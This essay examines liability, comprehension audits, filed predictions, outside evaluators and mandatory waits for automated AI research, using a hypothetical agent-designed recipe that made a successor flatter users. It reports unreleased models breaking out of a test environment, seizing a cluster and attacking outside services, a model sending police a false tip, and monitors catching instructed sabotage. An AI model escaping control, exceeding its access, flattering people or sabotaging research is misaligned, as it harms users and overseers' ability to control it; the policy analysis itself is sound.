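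The same reasoning applies to the engineer who approved the cheaper training recipe. Flattery was a foreseeable kind of effect, whatever form it took. Counting the dropped Welsh examples would have been an easy precaution, and the engineer isn't excused because other companies don't count languages either. Negligence law mostly compensates people for injury and damaged property, so Welsh speakers would probably have no claim, but the law is still a fair guide to what the engineer should have found out.

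### Defects nobody could have discovered

In a negligence case, the injured person has to prove carelessness. European product law is stricter, because even careful makers must pay for the harm their defective products cause. The newest version, Directive 2024/2853, covers software, including AI systems, and applies from 9 December 2026, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and most damage to private property and data.

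Under the development-risk defence, the maker is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence for some kinds of product. The relevant time continues after the sale for software that the maker still controls, for instance by sending out updates.

Judges have read the older version of this defence narrowly. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that a maker is judged by the most advanced knowledge it could have obtained, whatever the rest of its industry knew. The court's adviser said that a European company could fairly miss, for example, research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. In 2001 an English judge rejected the defence in a case about blood transfusions that had infected more than a hundred people with hepatitis C, because the suppliers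 knew that some bags carried the virus, even though they had no way to tell which.

No court has yet applied these rulings to a language model. If one did, a developer could hardly use the defence for flattery, because the risk is well known even if it is hard to find in a particular model. The defence would have been much stronger in 2024 for a trait that passed between models through lists of numbers, because nobody had yet described this effect, called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, so developers now know enough to look for it.

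### Choosing an unpredictable process

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn break the usual link between control and blame. We hold people responsible for what they could foresee and influence, but neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that keeps learning can foresee what it will do later. As a result, no one can justly be held responsible for some of the harms it causes. Matthias called this a "responsibility gap". He thought society had to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

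The usual reply is that someone chose to use the process and could foresee that it would be unpredictable. English law similarly holds the keeper of a dangerous animal, such as a tiger, liable for the injuries it causes, even if the keeper was careful and could not have guessed whom it would attack. The engineer likewise chose to let an agent design the recipe and to read only one page about it.

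This seems a good answer to who should pay. It is less convincing about blame, because taking a known gamble is different from intending the harm. There may also be no one person who made the choice when thousands of employees and tens of thousands of agents share the work. Regardless of who is to blame for any harm, there is a duty beforehand to do what a sensible person would do on learning that a process is unpredictable. For automated AI research, that means knowing how much of the work AI does, keeping people who understand each change, writing down predictions before training, letting outsiders inspect the work, and having the time and authority to stop.

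### Knowing how much of the work AI does

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of automation and its effects.

| Type | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; how people, AI and mixed teams compare; whether monitors catch an AI system that researchers have told to sabotage the work; signs of misalignment; the computing power needed to reach a fixed score |
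| Surveys | Staff views of how much AI helps; AI's part in major decisions |
| Records of work | How researchers spend their time; faults in AI's output, by how closely people checked it; AI's attempts to subvert research |
| Company data | Number and performance of researchers; uses of computing power; capital's share of spending; what AI may do without approval |

The last item is one of the easiest to provide, because a company only has to write down which actions its agents may take alone and which need a person's consent. Anyone who read the list would learn whether an agent could change a successor's training data with only one engineer's approval.

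Each measure has weaknesses. Test scores leave out the vaguer parts of research, and companies with poor results may not publish them. Seeing an AI system sabotage an experiment when instructed to does not show whether it would do so unprompted. Chan and colleagues therefore want the measures read together. They would worry, for example, if AI took a larger part in major decisions while faults in its output became more common.

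They also think some of the figures are too sensitive to publish, and suggest that governments collect them in confidence and perhaps release only industry totals. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, prefers publication in most cases. It argues that the leading American and Chinese companies already know most of the general technical facts, so publishing them would give little away. It notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, data and training in detail in 2020. One figure on its list, the difference in ability between a company's internal models and its public ones, would be especially useful to outsiders. The institute would leave most of this disclosure voluntary, though, and legally require only information about how companies manage risk.

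*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* criticises such measures for arriving late and having no threshold for action. A company may know that AI leads 26% of its research, but nobody has said whether it should act at 40% or at 80%. The measures can still show people where to look. A sharp rise in the number of training changes that engineers approve based on summaries would be a good reason to examine some of those changes, including the cheaper recipe.

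### People who can explain the change

The audits in that paper's title are a way to do this. An auditor picks a piece of research and questions the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield give the example of a change to a training recipe. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it, however much of it AI did.

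The team gets little notice, so that it can't cram. The meeting lasts perhaps ninety minutes. People may use software to find and display their work, but they may not have AI answer for them. What they need to know depends on the subject:

| Depth required | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design; how the software behaves; how the team worked and why it made its choices |
| Familiarity | The main findings; the analysis of results |
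| Limited | What happens inside the model; the root causes of its behaviour |

To pass, the team needs at least one person who can adequately answer each question in the top row, and at least one who can show they have thought properly about each question in the second. One critical gap is enough for the team to fail, but nobody has to explain a model's behaviour better than the field as a whole can.

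After a failure, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. A unit that keeps failing loses its permission to release and has to withdraw what it has already released. The team can appeal, but the halt continues in the meantime. After a minor failure, the team gets a conditional pass with a deadline. The results don't count against individuals in their performance reviews, which should make people more willing to admit what they don't know.

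The paper illustrates the standard with two fictional cases. In the first, a team has built software that runs many training experiments and automatically promotes the best model. The team leader explains the design well but wrongly says that the software excludes experiments that stop early. The code actually fills in their missing scores with typical ones, so a broken experiment could win. The team fails the standard, even though colleagues had reviewed every change and all the usual indicators looked healthy. In the second, an engineer repeats a test that gave an odd result, gets a normal one, and sends off the report without finding the cause. The engineer reasons poorly but passes, because they know what they did and what remains unexplained.

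The engineer with the one-page summary would almost certainly fail the audit, because nobody on the team could explain the agent's forty trials. To pass, the team would have had to learn which examples the recipe dropped, and somebody might then have noticed the Welsh ones. The audit might not have prevented the flattery, because the reasons for a model's behaviour are in the bottom row of the table. A team could understand its recipe thoroughly, pass, and still get a successor that flatters people. The audit tests whether people know what they did. They need that knowledge to predict the effects, but it is often not enough.

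Auditors can examine only a sample. If a share *f* of all the work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. The method is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding, but it is likely to miss a single bad recipe unless the auditors have a reason to pick it.

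No company has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company for money or access may go easy on it. They also warn that the engineer could become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a machine they could not control. To prevent this, they propose holding the whole team responsible, and only for things it could have understood.

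### Predictions on file

Understanding a change and predicting its effects are separate skills. To test prediction, a company would need to file a list of expected side effects before each training run and score it against the results afterward.

Medicine offers some evidence that recording plans in advance changes what people learn. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large trials of heart treatments and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later. Around 2000, researchers began having to register in advance which result they would judge the treatment by. Better ordinary care may explain part of the drop, but researchers could also no longer choose their measure of success afterwards.

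Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, set out five principles for a law on advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The first would require companies to assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The timing matters because Anthropic's June 2026 proposal had asked for a risk report at least every six months. Under that schedule, a company could approve a new recipe the day after one report and replace the resulting model before the next.

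Zvi Mowshowitz supports the requirement in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubts that anyone can specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't game. He says Anthropic itself wrote one document to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its real policy. A company could likewise give every outcome a 5% chance, or make no predictions. Scoring the predictions would expose such habits if someone outside the company kept the lists of them.

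Liability can also discourage engineers from recording their predictions. If an engineer writes that there is a 30% chance the successor will flatter users, and the flattery does harm, the note is excellent evidence that the harm was foreseeable, so a cautious lawyer might tell the engineer to write less. European product law weakens that incentive, because the development-risk defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, and a court can presume a defect if the company refuses to hand over evidence. In aviation, American pilots have been able since 1976 to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for unintentional ones. Courts could give engineers similar protection by treating a prediction that led to a proper test as evidence of care.

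A list can help even if the engineer has not thought of Welsh. An entry such as "worse at rare kinds of text: 40%" requires a test, and the obvious one is to count what the recipe drops.

### Outsiders in the building

The people who make these predictions usually want the training run to go ahead. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This access suits automated research, where evidence of a mistake may be in an agent's records but not in the finished model.

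Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six people from METR have this access, and the company compares them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

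Even narrow redactions can hide the information outsiders need most. METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research is public, but most of the reasoning behind it is not. Mowshowitz calls the commitment to give outsiders access excellent, but thinks the companies have delivered less than they promised because they have trade secrets to protect. The small number of evaluators also limits how closely they can monitor the agents. About 30,000 agents are at work at any one time on one Anthropic platform, so each of the six evaluators would have 5,000 to watch.

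An evaluator invited by a company also has a reason to avoid displeasing it. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require outside evaluation. As The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains, the evaluators would have no financial ties to the company, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators. Present arrangements have no such system.

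Bank supervision also shows that supervisors can find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had a list of 31 weaknesses it had not fixed. They had found many of the problems but had not forced the bank to deal with them in time. Similarly, an evaluator who read the agent's forty trials could report that nobody had counted the languages, but could not stop the training run.

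### Time to look and authority to stop

In July 2026, staff of leading AI companies wrote a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow, or "deliberately pace", automated AI development. More than 1,300 people had signed it by the time the Institute for Progress assessed it. The institute found evidence for the claim that companies are getting close to full automation. It thought the claims that automation is dangerous and that pacing would help rested more on argument.

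The letter does not define pacing, so the institute offers a definition in which experts would identify the kinds of automated research likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research, to society's defences, or to spreading existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) likewise expected progress to "still seem fast" after a slowdown.

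Under Amodei's November outline, which is more specific, companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop a still more powerful one. The government could block models it judged unsafe. Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports. The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. On the same day, OpenAI's founders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each company proving its safeguards before going further, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

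A wait does not stop research, because the previous model keeps working. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs the company

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days of work at the new pace.

| Research speed with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old speed | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
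| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule is a small burden while each model is only slightly better than the last. The burden is greatest after a big jump, when people have the most to learn about the new model but a company also has the strongest reason to get around the rule. The company might say that a half-trained version doesn't count as a new model, or that an agent was fixing bugs rather than developing a successor.

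The wait is useful only if people discover problems during it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent the police a false tip about a murder, so a 60-day wait would have ended before the discovery. Ordinary testing would probably reveal within weeks that the successor from the cheaper recipe flattered people. A wait would let the company go back to the old weights before the successor had written or graded any training data for the next model. Otherwise, the next model might already have the same fault by the time testing revealed it.

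Some members of Congress think all this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Representative Ro Khanna wants to halt self-improving AI and make companies criminally as well as financially liable for what their systems do, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, now and in the future. This matters because a right to stop an agent is of little use to a company that doesn't know where all its agents are running. Amodei rejects a pause but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

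### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They can comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025 or show compliance in another way. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with catastrophic risks from the largest developers' models. The American federal framework is voluntary and follows an executive order of June 2026.

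| Requirement | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | US voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing how much research AI does | No figures, though companies consider a model's ability to automate AI research | No | No |
| People who understand each change | No | No | No |
| Predictions before training | In part: estimates of when a model will reach the next level of risk | In part: published methods for assessing risk, and regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | No |
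| Outsiders with access | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Only a statement of how far outsiders took part | Government access up to 30 days before release |
| Time and power to stop | Companies must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable by their own criteria; the Commission can demand a model's withdrawal | No wait; fines of up to $1 million per violation | No |

Legal duties are weakest for internal use. The EU AI Act's duties apply to models on the market, and its preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, unless they are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A company could argue that an internal research agent falls outside the Act, and a regulator could reply that the agent is essential to the company's next product. SB 53 covers internal use but requires no disclosure specific to automated research.

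In July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress concludes that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. Another, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports on an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can substantially speed up AI research.

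The voluntary framework may also not be entirely voluntary. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The American government can evidently stop a model's release, but companies and the public do not know what would lead it to do so. That same month Amodei argued that transparency laws like SB 53 were no longer enough and that governments should require tests like those for aircraft.

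### Capture, rivals and misplaced lines

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. He argues that the costs are fixed, so they weigh most on companies that make many small, specialised models. The figures for the pilot of comprehension audits support his argument. It would take about 1,150 hours, which is some 6% of a ten-person start-up's working year but 0.02% of a 3,000-person company's. Lawmakers can deal with this by exempting small developers, as California did in SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Small models can still be dangerous, but automated research at the frontier takes chips and money that few start-ups have.

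Capture can also happen when a company writes rules that suit it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework was most detailed about pre-emption, which would stop states from passing their own laws. Most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the framework depends on did not exist yet. Amodei, by contrast, wants states to remain free to go further than a federal law in most areas.

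Sacks would rely on product liability instead. Liability gives companies a reason to look for defects, and it doesn't require officials to know in advance what to look for. But it works only after someone has been hurt and can prove the cause, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. It also wouldn't help the Welsh speakers. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, which seems right.

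A harder objection is that rivals may not stop. Amodei opposes a pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first, and he would combine slower development with tight controls on chip exports. The Institute for Progress thinks the United States could enforce rules on its own companies today through ordinary legal action, but that an agreement with China would need better ways to check compliance. It recommends building a data centre whose activity inspectors could fully verify, and developing ways to monitor computing power from outside. The objection is strong against a long halt but much weaker against audits and written predictions, which take hours, or a 90-day wait that delays a company by 15 days.

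The last objection is that a precise rule may miss the danger. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk people fear. In 2024 an international group of scientists declared that no AI system should improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The company could claim that the cheaper recipe respected that line, because the engineer had set the agent its task and explicitly approved the recipe. Thresholds for catastrophic risks such as bioweapons would also miss it, because the harms in this case were flattery and bad Welsh.

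Lawmakers can allow for this by having a red line start an inquiry rather than decide its outcome. If AI's share of research passed some figure, for example, the company would face more audits, so the exact figure would not matter much. The auditors might then ask the engineer why the recipe drops the easy examples, and they would not accept "the agent recommended it" as an answer.
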